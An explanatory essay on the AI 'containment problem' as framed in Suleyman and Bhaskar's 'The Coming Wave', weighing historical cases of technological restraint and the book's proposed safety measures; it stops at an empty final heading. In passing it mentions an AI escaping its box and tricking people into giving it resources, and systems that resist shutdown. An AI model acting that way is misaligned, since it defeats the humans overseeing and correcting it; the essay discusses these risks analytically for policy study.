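# The Containment Problem as Framed by AI Industry Leaders

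## What is the containment problem, and who raised it?

The containment problem is the difficulty of keeping control over a powerful technology as it spreads. AI executives' current use of the phrase comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book about artificial intelligence and synthetic biology (the design and engineering of living organisms) by the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and the writer Michael Bhaskar. They argue that people have almost never managed to hold back a useful technology, but will have to do so with these two. Suleyman and others in the industry have since concluded from this argument that companies should not build or release AI they cannot contain.

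Suleyman founded DeepMind, an AI company in London, with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010. Google bought it in 2014. He moved to a policy job at Google in 2019 and left in 2022 to start Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 he became chief executive of Microsoft AI, then a new division for consumer products, and he still heads it. Bhaskar is a writer and publisher based in the UK. He was a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind from 2017 to 2019, according to the author note for Bhaskar and Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* at the Next Big Idea Club, a book club.

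The case for containing AI came from people close to the companies that make it. When the book appeared, Inflection had raised more than a billion dollars and was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. In September 2023 Suleyman told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a strong interest in AI risk, that his argument against giving away future powerful models involved "a bit of a total conflict of interest". He added that he still believed he was right.

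### What the book means by the term

The book's glossary defines containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Chapter 3, in the extract that Rowe (2025) reprinted for the publisher in *FROM THE PAGE*, extends this ability to every stage of a technology's development and use. Chapter 1 uses the word slightly differently, for the "interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms" meant to provide that ability. The difference matters whenever someone announces that containment is in place, because a company or government can have plenty of mechanisms and still lack the ability.

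The glossary defines "the containment problem" as technology's "predisposition to diffuse widely in waves" and to have effects, some of them harmful, that nobody can predict or control. Tools spread as they get cheaper and easier to use, and their effects can surprise the people who made them. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and for helping the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. The makers of early refrigerators did not know that their coolants would damage the ozone layer.

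Suleyman uses "containment" more broadly than computer scientists, who had already used it to mean isolating one AI system from the outside world, also known as boxing. He told 80,000 Hours that the primary threat to the nation-state was "the proliferation of power", by which he meant small groups, or even individuals, acquiring capacities that only states used to have. He considered the idea of a model that "gets out of the box" and tricks people into giving it more resources a distraction. He expected people to misuse AI soon, and thought the danger of a system acting on its own, against human efforts to control it, was roughly ten years away.

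Others have defined the containment problem differently from the glossary. Penguin's *Michael Bhaskar* page describes it as "the task of maintaining control over powerful technologies". A reviewer for NDU Press (2025), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, treated it as the question of how to contain the unforeseen results of giving individuals and groups so much more power. These are reasonable readings, but the glossary's version is more useful because it makes a claim about how technologies behave that historical evidence could contradict. It already has critics. *AI's Wave* (2024), a review of the book by the scholars Mitcham and Fuchs, says that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic.

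### The kinds of AI in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one when the book came out, but newer models have long since passed it. A company trains such a model by adjusting its internal values, called parameters or weights. Suleyman (2024) wrote in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Containment for AI* that the largest models had gone from millions of parameters to trillions.

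When a developer publishes those weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. This is the clearest case of spread in AI. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the release of Llama 2, which Meta published in 2023, had not materially raised the risk of catastrophe. He feared what would happen if companies kept publishing every new generation.

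An AI agent carries out tasks, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Suleyman's examples in *Foreign Affairs* range from organising a birthday party to setting up and running a whole line of business. In an interview for Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), he proposed a test in which an AI is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million within a few months. It would have to devise a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate the price and market the result, with human help mainly where the law requires it. Agents have since become an everyday product. The technology journalist Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, described Microsoft bringing them to home computers that run Windows 11.

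Superintelligence is the most speculative of these terms. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), an essay Microsoft AI published that November, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond it. The book had set a higher bar for AGI, which had to outperform the smartest humans in every cognitive skill, so AGI in the book's sense is already some way towards superintelligence in the essay's sense.

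### Three senses of one word

With those terms in hand it is easier to see that "containment" does three different jobs in these texts, sometimes within a few paragraphs.

One sense of containment is limiting the spread of a technology. This is the sense closest to the glossary's containment problem. Chapter 3 of the book states that containment sometimes means "the ability to stop a technology from proliferating in the first place". Containment in this sense depends on how many people, companies and states have the technology, not on how well each of them behaves.

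Containment can also mean limiting what a single AI system can do. In the Microsoft essay, Suleyman asks how anyone will contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and he defines "contain" as "secure and control". His answer includes "real restrictions on autonomy". A company could do all this well inside its own data centres without affecting what its competitors build or publish.

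The last sense of containment is keeping society able to refuse a technology. The *Foreign Affairs* essay calls for licensing, critics on company staffs and guaranteed access to advanced systems, so that humanity stays "capable, at the limit, of saying no". This requires somebody to have the authority to stop a project, and the project must then actually stop. Suleyman told Marketplace that when he researched the book he found few cases of people turning a technology down. It is also unclear who would do the refusing. Mitcham and Fuchs complain that the book's "we" can mean the authors, AI researchers, the West or all of humanity, and they quote its own admission that "there is no functional 'we' here". That admission is a bigger problem for this sense of containment than for the others, because a society cannot refuse a technology if it has no means of deciding together, whereas a laboratory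 can restrict its own model without a collective decision.

Suleyman's book lists planes among the inventions that grew cheaper and spread everywhere. Yet in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview from the week the book came out, he called modern aircraft a containment success because "an extremely strict licensing regime" had made them so safe. He can hold both views only because he uses "containment" in two senses. Regulators controlled how companies build planes and who flies them, but nobody stopped aviation from spreading. Their success tells us very little about whether anyone could keep a dangerous AI model out of most people's hands.

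Suleyman's emphasis has also shifted. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that the obsession with superintelligence had been a "seismic distraction", and that Inflection was not trying to build one. Two years later he announced that he would lead Microsoft's new superintelligence team, and in that announcement he worried most about containing a single, constantly improving system. By November 2026, Abhijith M B reported, he was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. The change is smaller than it looks, since in 2023 he had already named self-improvement and autonomy as capabilities he would step back from when the time came. But a reader who applies the book's definition to the later essay will misread it, because the essay is mainly about a tool that its owners may be unable to control, whereas the book is mainly about too many people having a powerful tool.

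### How containment differs from alignment

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want. In the Microsoft essay, Suleyman describes it as making a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them. Containment means restricting what the system can do, or who can have it, without changing its goals. In principle, either could work without the other. A perfectly contained system might have terrible goals but no way to act on them, and a perfectly aligned one would need no restraints to stop it from turning on people.

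Alignment does much less to address spread. A model that faithfully does what its user wants is dangerous if that user wants to make a pathogen, because its obedience helps the person cause harm. Suleyman conceded to 80,000 Hours that models could coach somebody through making a biological or chemical weapon, though he thought developers could remove much of that knowledge. Because people can misuse even an aligned model in this way, the book could treat containment as the larger problem.

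Suleyman wants superintelligence to be both aligned and contained permanently, because a system that keeps changing could outgrow any single check. He has not always distinguished the two terms. According to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), he told Axios at the end of November 2026 that "if we can't align it we should not build it". The same report describes this as a call to stop developing models that companies cannot reliably control, which sounds more like containment. The distinction matters in practice because an inspector can check a system's access to the internet or its own code much more easily than its goals.

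### What Suleyman takes from the Cold War

"Containment" was once the name of an American foreign policy. The diplomat George Kennan argued for holding the Soviet Union behind its borders through hard power and economic and cultural pressure. In *Foreign Affairs*, Suleyman calls for an effort on a similar scale. He wants a generation-long programme, based on laws and treaties, that covers every area of policy at once. He also wants technology companies to change their culture and citizens to form a mass movement.

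He told Axios that he does not see technology as a Soviet-style adversary, and in the essay he seeks a balance of power "between humans and their tools". He also rejects putting AI in a sealed box, except for a few things such as rogue AI malware. He writes that the aim is "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled". This seems to conflict with a glossary entry that includes closing technologies down. The two are consistent if society keeps the power to stop a technology but hopes not to use it, which is also the most natural reading of "at the limit".

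The comparison is weaker than it first appears because Kennan's policy put pressure on a government, which can weigh the consequences and back down. AI models in general cannot be pressured that way, so containing the technology means restricting the people who build and use it, who work for rival companies and rival states. Suleyman's own proposals include such restrictions. Axios reported his view that the reasoning behind American export controls against China could also apply within the United States, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

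The relevant sense of containment depends on the question. Whether history shows containment to be impossible and whether it can survive national borders and downloadable models are mostly questions about spread. Whether people can control a system more capable than themselves is a question about limits on that system. Microsoft's practice and other companies' safety rules also concern limits on particular systems, since a company governs its own models but not its rivals'. The demand that AI be containable before anyone builds it depends on refusal, as does any attempt to write containment into law, because neither means much unless somebody can say no and enforce it. The ten steps that Suleyman and Bhaskar propose, from computer code to international treaties, draw on all three senses. Each past success is evidence only for the kind of containment it achieved.

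## Why is containment said to be both impossible and necessary?

Chapter 1 of *The Coming Wave* has the title "Containment Is Not Possible", and chapter 13 has the title "Containment Must Be Possible". Suleyman and Bhaskar mean both, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and so they spread.
2. AI and synthetic biology have four features that make them harder to contain than earlier technologies.
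3. States, companies and researchers have strong reasons to keep developing them, whatever regulators do.
4. If they spread without control, somebody will sooner or later cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident.
5. Control tight enough to rule that out could require a surveillance state, while a halt would leave societies stagnant and exposed.
6. So people have to find a "narrow path" between openness and closure, and containment is how they stay on it.

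Premises 1 to 3 are reasons to think containment is impossible, and premises 4 and 5 are reasons to think people need it anyway. None is silly, but some have much better support than others.

### Why useful technologies spread

Technology spreads through ordinary commerce. Someone turns a scientific discovery into a useful product, other people want it, and rival makers compete to sell it. Competition makes the product better and cheaper, which attracts more buyers and helps people invent other things. Suleyman and Bhaskar call the result a wave when it forms around a general-purpose technology, such as printing or electricity, that extends what people can do in many fields. They cite a study that found only 24 of these technologies in all of history. Seven appeared in the ten thousand years before 1000 BCE, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years.

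Suleyman gave two examples of technologies spreading in *Foreign Affairs*. In the 1440s Europe had one printing press, Gutenberg's in Mainz, and fifty years later it had about 1,000. Eight years after inventing the first practical automobile in 1885, Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars. A little over a century later, the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. The Benz example is more useful because it shows that a slow start is a poor predictor of how widely a technology will spread.

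Suleyman calls this pattern a "seemingly immutable law" of foundational technologies. But people call a technology foundational only once it has spread. A machine that found no buyers, or that a government stopped early, never got onto the list of 24. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) points out that the world "barely pursues any technologies" out of all those it could. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a set of six short historical case studies, likewise concludes that general-purpose technologies are a flawed comparison for judging whether people can restrain AI.

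This criticism has limits. In 2010, nobody knew that AI would spread as printing presses and engines had, so those examples alone were a poor basis for judging whether it could be stopped. By 2026, AI is plainly profitable and widely used, so the comparison is fair for AI as a whole. It is a much worse guide to particular systems that nobody has built yet.

### The four features

Asymmetry means that a small group can have disproportionately large effects. Suleyman and Bhaskar give the example of software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers who rigged drones with small explosives at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and destroyed Russian vehicles and a supply base. At a seminar on technology risks that Suleyman attended before the COVID-19 pandemic, a professor argued that one person could probably already kill a billion people with a DNA synthesiser, a benchtop machine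 that costs a few tens of thousands of dollars.

The others at the seminar did not believe it, which Suleyman attributes to "pessimism aversion", his term for the habit of avoiding dark forecasts. This is a poor answer because some of their doubts were about facts, such as whether such a disease would be hard to create and whether someone could obtain the hardware. Those doubts could be wrong, but explaining the doubters' psychology does not show that.

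Hyper-evolution means that these technologies tend to improve faster than institutions can adjust. In his 2024 essay, Suleyman reported that the computation used to train large AI models had grown a billionfold in a decade. Omni-use means that one technology serves a huge range of purposes, so a rule aimed at a harmful use tends to restrict useful ones too. Autonomy means that a system can act with little or no human oversight.

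The book's glossary overstates the case by calling these features unique to the coming wave. Computers have been omni-use for decades, and Suleyman's own examples of asymmetry include the computer virus. Autonomy is the most plausibly new of the four. Asymmetry, hyper-evolution and omni-use all make it more dangerous for many people to have a technology, whereas autonomy makes a technology harder to control even when only one careful company has it.

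### How strong are the incentives?

Suleyman and Bhaskar name three incentives: competition between states, enormous financial rewards, and a research culture in which scientists publish openly. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an article drawn from the book, Suleyman says that every country wants to be at the technological frontier but is also afraid of what it will find there. He writes that "advantage and control point in opposing directions" and concludes that regulation is necessary but will not be enough.

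The incentives are large, but it is less clear that they are irresistible. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure as unlimited, and so see a regulation as worthless unless it would stop every dangerous project. She offers penicillin as an example of a valuable technology that nobody rushed to develop. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay shows that being valuable is not enough to get a technology built quickly. It does not show that people can hold back a technology they want, because it came from neglect rather than restraint.

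Believing in the law of spread may also help make it true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has "real consequences". A company that expects its rivals to build a dangerous system anyway has little reason to hold back. So when the head of an AI company announces that spread is inevitable, he gives his competitors a reason to hurry, even if he meant to warn them.

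### The dilemma and the narrow path

If the incentives do prevent containment, Suleyman and Bhaskar worry about engineered pandemics, automated wars and huge cyberattacks. They concede that each may be unlikely, but base their case on how bad it would be. Frightened governments might respond by watching everyone all the time, which is the dystopia. The remaining option is to refuse the technology, but they doubt that states or companies would agree to this, and they add that technologically stagnant societies are "historically unstable and prone to collapse".

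They call this the dilemma, because both having the new technologies and lacking them could end in disaster. The narrow path between these outcomes gets narrower over time, because the technologies become harder to control without intrusive methods as they get cheaper and more powerful.

The claim about stagnation is the weakest part of this argument, because halting the largest AI models would not halt technology. A society that stopped at the AI of 2023 would still have the rest of its science and industry, and could keep developing vaccines and solar panels. The claim about lost benefits is more serious. Suleyman thinks people need AI to deal with climate change and ageing populations. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, reports that people who worry about humanity's long-term future tend to agree that aligned AI could help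 against other global risks. But this is a reason to build such AI eventually. Society would lose far fewer of these benefits from a ten-year delay than from a permanent ban, and the book's argument tends to conflate the two.

The claim about surveillance is better, though it depends on how far the technology has already spread. To prevent a catastrophe that anyone with a laptop could cause, a government has to watch everyone with a laptop. If causing one takes a giant data centre, the government only has to watch those data centres. The dilemma is therefore worst after a dangerous capability has become cheap, and anyone who takes it seriously should want to act before then.

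### From "must be possible" to "is possible"

Suleyman ends Chapter 1 by admitting that containment does not look possible and insisting that, for everyone's sake, it must be. As logic, this fails, because something can be necessary without being possible, as when a patient needs a cure that does not exist. A reviewer for Strategic Studies Quarterly, a US Air Force journal, complained that Suleyman undermines his own call to action by showing that earlier attempts at containment largely failed.

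But he probably didn't mean it as a proof. He hedges the claim that containment is impossible with phrases like "it appears" and "on the face of it", and he writes that he would like nothing more than to be wrong about it. On a charitable reading, "not possible" means that nobody can contain these technologies with today's institutions and incentives, and "must be possible" is a refusal to accept that situation. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, similarly argues that inventors cannot foresee all the effects of their work, but their early decisions still shape the outcome, so they have no excuse for not trying.

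An attempt at containment can be worth making even if it will probably fail. It is worth making if its cost is less than the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the amount the attempt lowers the chance of that catastrophe. When the loss is enormous, a small reduction in the chance can be enough. For example, an attempt that lowers the chance by only one percentage point is worth any cost below a hundredth of the loss.

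This is a decent argument, but it has two limits. First, trying to contain a technology can do serious harm, since Suleyman himself thinks that some kinds of control lead to dystopia. The argument therefore supports some containment measures and counts against others, rather than justifying "containment" in general. Second, it fails if *p* is zero, because if the spread of technology were an immutable law, no loss would be large enough to make the effort worthwhile. The case for trying depends on the law having exceptions, and it helps to know what sort of technology is likely to be one.

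### Nine questions about containability

For this purpose, the book lists nine questions to ask of any technology, and Suleyman reprinted them in his 2023 article. He answers only some of them for any one technology. The table below applies all nine to nuclear weapons, frontier AI and CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts nine nuclear-armed states, most of which deployed new nuclear-capable weapons in 2025 (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). The News reported that AI is thought to be used in nuclear command only for support work such as maintenance and monitoring.

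| Question | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have one use or many? | One | A handful, such as cooling, spray cans and foam | A great many. The same model can write software, tutor a child or help with a cyberattack |
| Is it moving from atoms to bits? | No. It needs uranium or plutonium | No. Factories make it | Largely. A trained model is a file, though training it takes a data centre |
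| Are price and complexity falling? | Not much | Both were low already | Yes for a given level of ability, but the newest models are still very expensive to train |
| Are there good alternatives? | Few, though some states rely on an ally's weapons | Yes | Narrower systems can do some of the work, but not all of it |
| Can a small user have a huge effect? | Yes, but only states have them | No. The harm came from everyone's use added together | Increasingly |
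| Can it act without people? | People still make the launch decisions | No | Yes, and more so with each generation |
| Does it give a large strategic advantage? | Yes | No | Yes, both economic and military |
| Does it favour attack or defence? | Attack, though states keep them mainly to deter | Neither | It helps both, and nobody knows which it helps more |
| Do scarce resources or hard engineering limit it? | Yes | Hardly | Yes for training, which needs advanced chips. Hardly at all for copying a published model |

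CFCs look easy to contain on most of Suleyman's questions, while frontier AI looks hard to contain on nearly all of them. Nuclear weapons give their owners a huge strategic advantage and one of them can destroy a city, so several of the answers suggest that they should have spread widely. But few states have them, so difficulty of manufacture seems to matter a lot. The questions would be more useful if Suleyman had said how to weigh one against another, because two people could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether a technology is containable.

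The scarce input for AI is advanced chips. Suleyman expects them to help containment only "in the near term". Their scarcity limits who can train a powerful model far more than who can copy one.

The list also leaves out whether outsiders can tell what somebody is doing, and a rule that nobody can check is worth little even if the other answers are favourable. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), another AI Impacts study, Rick Korzekwa notes that a half-built nuclear power plant is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training a new AI can look much like one updating a search engine.

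Still, people can change some of the answers. Suleyman wants developers to favour narrow systems over general ones and defensive uses over offensive ones. He also says that a system designed to need human intervention is less likely to get out of control. Used this way, the questions serve more as a list of ways developers could make AI easier to contain than as a forecast.

### Technologies that people have held back

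Suleyman and Bhaskar treat nuclear weapons as the only technology that anyone has even partly contained. They attribute this to the cost and difficulty of building the weapons and to the certainty of mutual destruction. In his essay, Suleyman called them "at best a very partial and uneasy exception", because thousands of warheads remain, new states keep trying to get them, and there have been many accidents. In one 1961 accident, an American bomber carrying a hydrogen bomb crashed in North Carolina, and only one of the bomb's safety mechanisms held.

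The current numbers give him some support. SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 4,012 of them deployed on missiles and aircraft. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists roughly 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use, about 130 more than a year before. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. The total number of warheads has fallen since the end of the Cold War, but SIPRI expects it to start rising.

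Even so, Suleyman understates the success of this case. Warhead counts and accidents show how the owners of nuclear weapons behave, not how far the weapons have spread. After eighty years, only nine states have them. Maas estimates that states began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. That is a considerable success in limiting spread, but not a permanent one. It rests partly on a bargain in which other states do without the weapons while the nuclear powers move towards disarmament, and the nuclear powers are now abandoning their commitment.

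CFCs are a cleaner counterexample. It is odd that the book does not treat them as one, since Suleyman explains in the nine questions that governments could ban them partly because cheaper and safer alternatives existed. CFCs had already spread around the world when scientists discovered the damage. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, every member of the United Nations eventually joined it, and apart from small exemptions, production ended in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. So governments can withdraw a cheap, useful and widespread technology. But people had to give up only the chemical, not their refrigerators. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to drop a dangerous design while keeping most of what people want from AI, which is only possible if a safer design does the job nearly as well.

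The ban on biological weapons is less reassuring. In a review, the historian Niall Ferguson named nuclear non-proliferation and the ban on chemical and biological weapons as the best examples of containment in the book. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing it. Korzekwa cites Soviet biological weapons research as the best example he knows of a government secretly doing what nearly everyone condemns. Grace includes biological weapons in her list of restrained technologies but wonders whether they "just aren't useful", which would make them easier to give up.

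Human germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in ways that their descendants inherit, is closer to AI in one respect. Its main tool, CRISPR, is cheap and common in laboratories, so nobody has stopped it from spreading. Scientists and governments have instead limited this one use of it. Grace finds the case notable because countries hold back without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks editing could make them more competitive. In 2018 a scientist in China announced that he had edited embryos that became living babies, and the Chinese authorities imprisoned him. The limit depends on scientists' disapproval and ordinary criminal law, and so far it has mostly held.

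### Is restraint more common than the book allows?

Maas has a long list of technologies that people abandoned or delayed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. For centuries, people in England did not build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas suspects that there are more cases, because historians record weapons that were built and used but mention those that were only planned briefly, if at all.

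Grace's examples are mostly civilian. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, paused their own research and then drew up rules prohibiting certain experiments. She offers the list as her best guess and has not studied each case in depth.

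These lists show that "every useful technology spreads" is false as a universal law. They are weaker evidence that people can restrain a technology they badly want. Maas concedes that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because of political infighting. He includes the early electric car, for example, and blames its decline on buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, though the limits of early batteries seem at least as likely an explanation. In another of his cases, from the early 1990s, DARPA, the American military's research agency, dropped a ten-year AI programme to build "machines that think" and put the money into more practical computing, but other people later built such machines.

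How much that matters depends on whether a delay counts. Suleyman and Bhaskar list the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing as a failure because Istanbul got an officially approved press about three hundred years later. Maas counts delays of decades or centuries as restraint, and by that standard the ban was very successful. The Ottoman case is discouraging if the aim is to keep AI out of the world forever, but even a delay of about thirty years would be a great success if the aim is to give researchers time to make AI safe.

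The best evidence on strong temptations comes from Korzekwa, who summarised three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. One covers solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most research into it. Another covers nuclear power, where he estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. The last covers human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for COVID-19 until regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks social norms did much to hold the technology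 back in all three cases, often backed by regulation.

Maas also acknowledges possible weaknesses in this evidence. His biggest doubt is that the benefits in these cases went mostly to society at large, so no single company or government stood to collect the trillions. AI companies expect to collect a great deal, so they are more tempted. The taboo on geoengineering research also proved fragile. After one prestigious scientist broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. The taboo had held while the field was tiny, whereas AI has a huge research literature and many people whose careers depend on it. He adds that earlier restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to pay off or when one institution controlled it, whereas AI earns money at every stage of its development and has many owners.

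The record is more hopeful than the book allows, but mainly for targets narrower than "AI". People have stopped particular weapons, chemicals and experiments, and have slowed whole industries. None of these cases involved pulling back a general-purpose technology that was already profitable and in daily use worldwide. This history therefore probably offers better support for containing specific capabilities or the very largest models, especially those that nobody depends on yet.

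How well restraint has to work depends on the kind of danger. With most technologies the risk grows with the amount in use, so two nuclear power plants are about twice as worrying as one, and a rule that most people obey removes most of the risk. The same is true of some AI misuse, such as fraud. But Korzekwa fears that a single very powerful system could endanger the whole world. The limits on germline editing survived a scientist who ignored them because he affected only a few children. If one AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a ban would have to work every time.

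## What measures was containment supposed to include?

The last numbered chapter of the book is called "Ten Steps Toward Containment". Suleyman and Bhaskar picture the steps as concentric circles, starting with computer code in a laboratory and widening until they take in the whole public. They think each step would be insufficient alone. Sorted by the kind of measure involved, the ten look like this:

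1. Technical safety: technical.
2. Audits: technical, though somebody has to require them.
3. Choke points: international, since the main example is a control on exports.
4. Makers: corporate.
5. Businesses: corporate.
6. Governments: regulatory.
7. Alliances: international.
8. Culture: partly corporate, but also a matter of how scientists everywhere behave.
9. Movements: none of these.
10. The narrow path, or coherence: none of these.

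### Technical safety and audits

Suleyman and Bhaskar want "an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety". Governments and companies would fund far more safety research, and the law would require companies to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on it. In October 2023, a group of leading AI researchers made a similar demand, asking companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, according to PYMNTS's *Top AI Researchers Demand One-Third of Funding for AI Safety & Regulation* (2023).

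The programme's hardest task would be to build a "bulletproof off switch" for any technology that threatens to run out of control. The book concedes that nobody knows how to do this for systems that are spread across many places and might resist. The most important item in the first step is therefore a research problem that someone must solve before anyone can adopt it as a rule.

Mitcham and Fuchs object to the comparison with Apollo. They borrow a distinction from the economist Richard Nelson between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. The moon landing was very difficult, but everyone agreed on what would count as success. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related point about organisation. It suggests that one big project might suit interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because researchers roughly agree on what they want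 from it. They agree much less about how to give an AI its goals, and a central project could discourage the unusual approaches that turn out to be safer. The money may therefore be well spent, but it should probably be divided among several projects.

The second step, audits, is much more concrete. Suleyman and Bhaskar want somebody to track harmful incidents and the large datasets that developers use for training. They want companies that sell access to their models to check who their customers are, as banks do. They also want every order for synthetic DNA screened. More ambitiously, they hope for mathematical proofs that an algorithm's actions will stay within safe limits, which would require somebody to define harm in mathematical terms first.

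In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Suleyman discussed with 80,000 Hours' Rob Wiblin who would do the auditing. He had supported giving academics access to models, but worried that a doctoral student who learned a company's secrets might soon take a job with a competitor. He preferred the security consultants whom companies already hire to try to break into their systems. They have a commercial reason to keep secrets, and they could still state publicly whether a company met a standard. This preference is sensible, but it matters a great deal who pays the consultants, because one who hopes for another contract from the same company also has a commercial reason to be lenient.

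### Choke points

The third step is to slow development by controlling scarce inputs. Suleyman and Bhaskar's main example is the American export controls of 7 October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips. They add that six companies dominate large-scale cloud computing. They want the delay only to gain time to test the off switch, build defensive technology and get laws passed.

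Suleyman was unsure how much delay the controls had caused. He told Wiblin that Chinese companies could still buy a weaker chip, the H800. He guessed that this slowed them down by 30% to 50%, but said they could make up the difference by buying more chips. He expected that being denied the next generation of chips would hurt them much more.

A bigger problem is that the example slows only one country. Export controls on China leave American companies free to go as fast as they like, and may even make them feel safer doing so. Suleyman's suggestion to Axios that the same thinking could apply inside the United States comes closer to the book's stated goal.

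### Makers and businesses

Suleyman and Bhaskar also think that AI's critics should help build it. Suleyman's reason, he told Wiblin, is that people who do not work with the latest models will always be a couple of years behind on safety.

Wiblin pointed out to Suleyman that Inflection was planning training runs 10 to 100 times the size of GPT-4's while he, its chief executive, was publishing a book about the need to slow down. Suleyman answered that the incentives to build these models were so strong that his staying out "certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood" that somebody would build them. That may be true, but all his competitors can say the same, and if they all act on it, nobody slows down. The fourth step also works against the third. It is a decent way to get safeguards into a particular model, because somebody has to design them, but it does nothing to limit how many people build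 such models. A company can also overrule a critic it employs more easily than one outside.

The book's fifth step, on businesses, is to create new kinds of company that combine profit with a social purpose. Suleyman had tried this, and what he told Wiblin about it is some of the best evidence on any of the ten steps.

When Google bought DeepMind, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. Later, Suleyman and his colleagues spent two years setting up an outside ethics board for Google with nine independent members. It had no legal power to block anything and saw only what the company chose to show it. Even with so little power, it lasted only about a week. Campaigners objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Three other members resigned, and then she did. The founders also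 wanted to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected, but after the board collapsed, Google's parent company, Alphabet, became too wary to go ahead.

Suleyman blames the political climate for much of this, but Alphabet could drop both plans because nothing obliged it to continue, whatever the climate. In an interview with Heuer (2024) in *AI and society*, he called such changes "incredibly difficult to push within established companies" but said that people absolutely need them anyway. If a founder with a say in decisions and a condition in the sale contract could not get this done, a company without such a founder seems unlikely to do it voluntarily.

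### Governments and alliances

The sixth step requires the most from governments. They should monitor developers, build technology themselves, and employ their own well-paid experts rather than rely on consultants. Only "responsible certified developers" should produce the most sophisticated AI systems. To keep a licence, a developer would have to follow binding safety and security standards, assess risks, keep records, and closely monitor how its systems behave in use.

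The same step covers tax. Suleyman and Bhaskar give the average American tax rate as 25% on labour and 5% on equipment and software, so the tax system rewards a company for replacing a worker with a machine. They would shift the burden towards capital, and suggest that giant companies might pay the public a fixed portion of their value as a dividend. This may be good policy, but it is odd to call it containment, because a tax that compensates people for the effects of a technology doesn't give anyone much more control over the technology.

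Suleyman was more specific with Wiblin. Inflection was one of seven companies that had just made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, on matters such as security testing, and Wiblin asked what should become law. Suleyman named three things:

- "scale audits", meaning that companies must disclose how large their latest model is;
- a framework for harmful capabilities, such as coaching somebody through making a biological weapon;
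- a ban on using AI models for electioneering.

He cared a lot about the last of these. He thought a chatbot should not even explain the difference between two candidates. He answered the objection that people could use downloadable models anyway by saying that the big providers should at least forbid electioneering in their terms of service. That is much weaker than a law, since a company writes its own terms and can change them.

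For the seventh step, the book calls for an equivalent of the nuclear treaties. It also proposes an international AI Audit Authority, which would not regulate, build or control technology. Suleyman and Bhaskar insist that nobody can make technology safe without working with adversaries. They are probably right, but choke points were supposed to buy time for "international alliances", and the book describes the chip controls as America declaring war on China. Countries have negotiated arms treaties with rivals they were also trying to weaken, so it is possible to do both, but the book does not explain how.

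### Culture, movements and the narrow path

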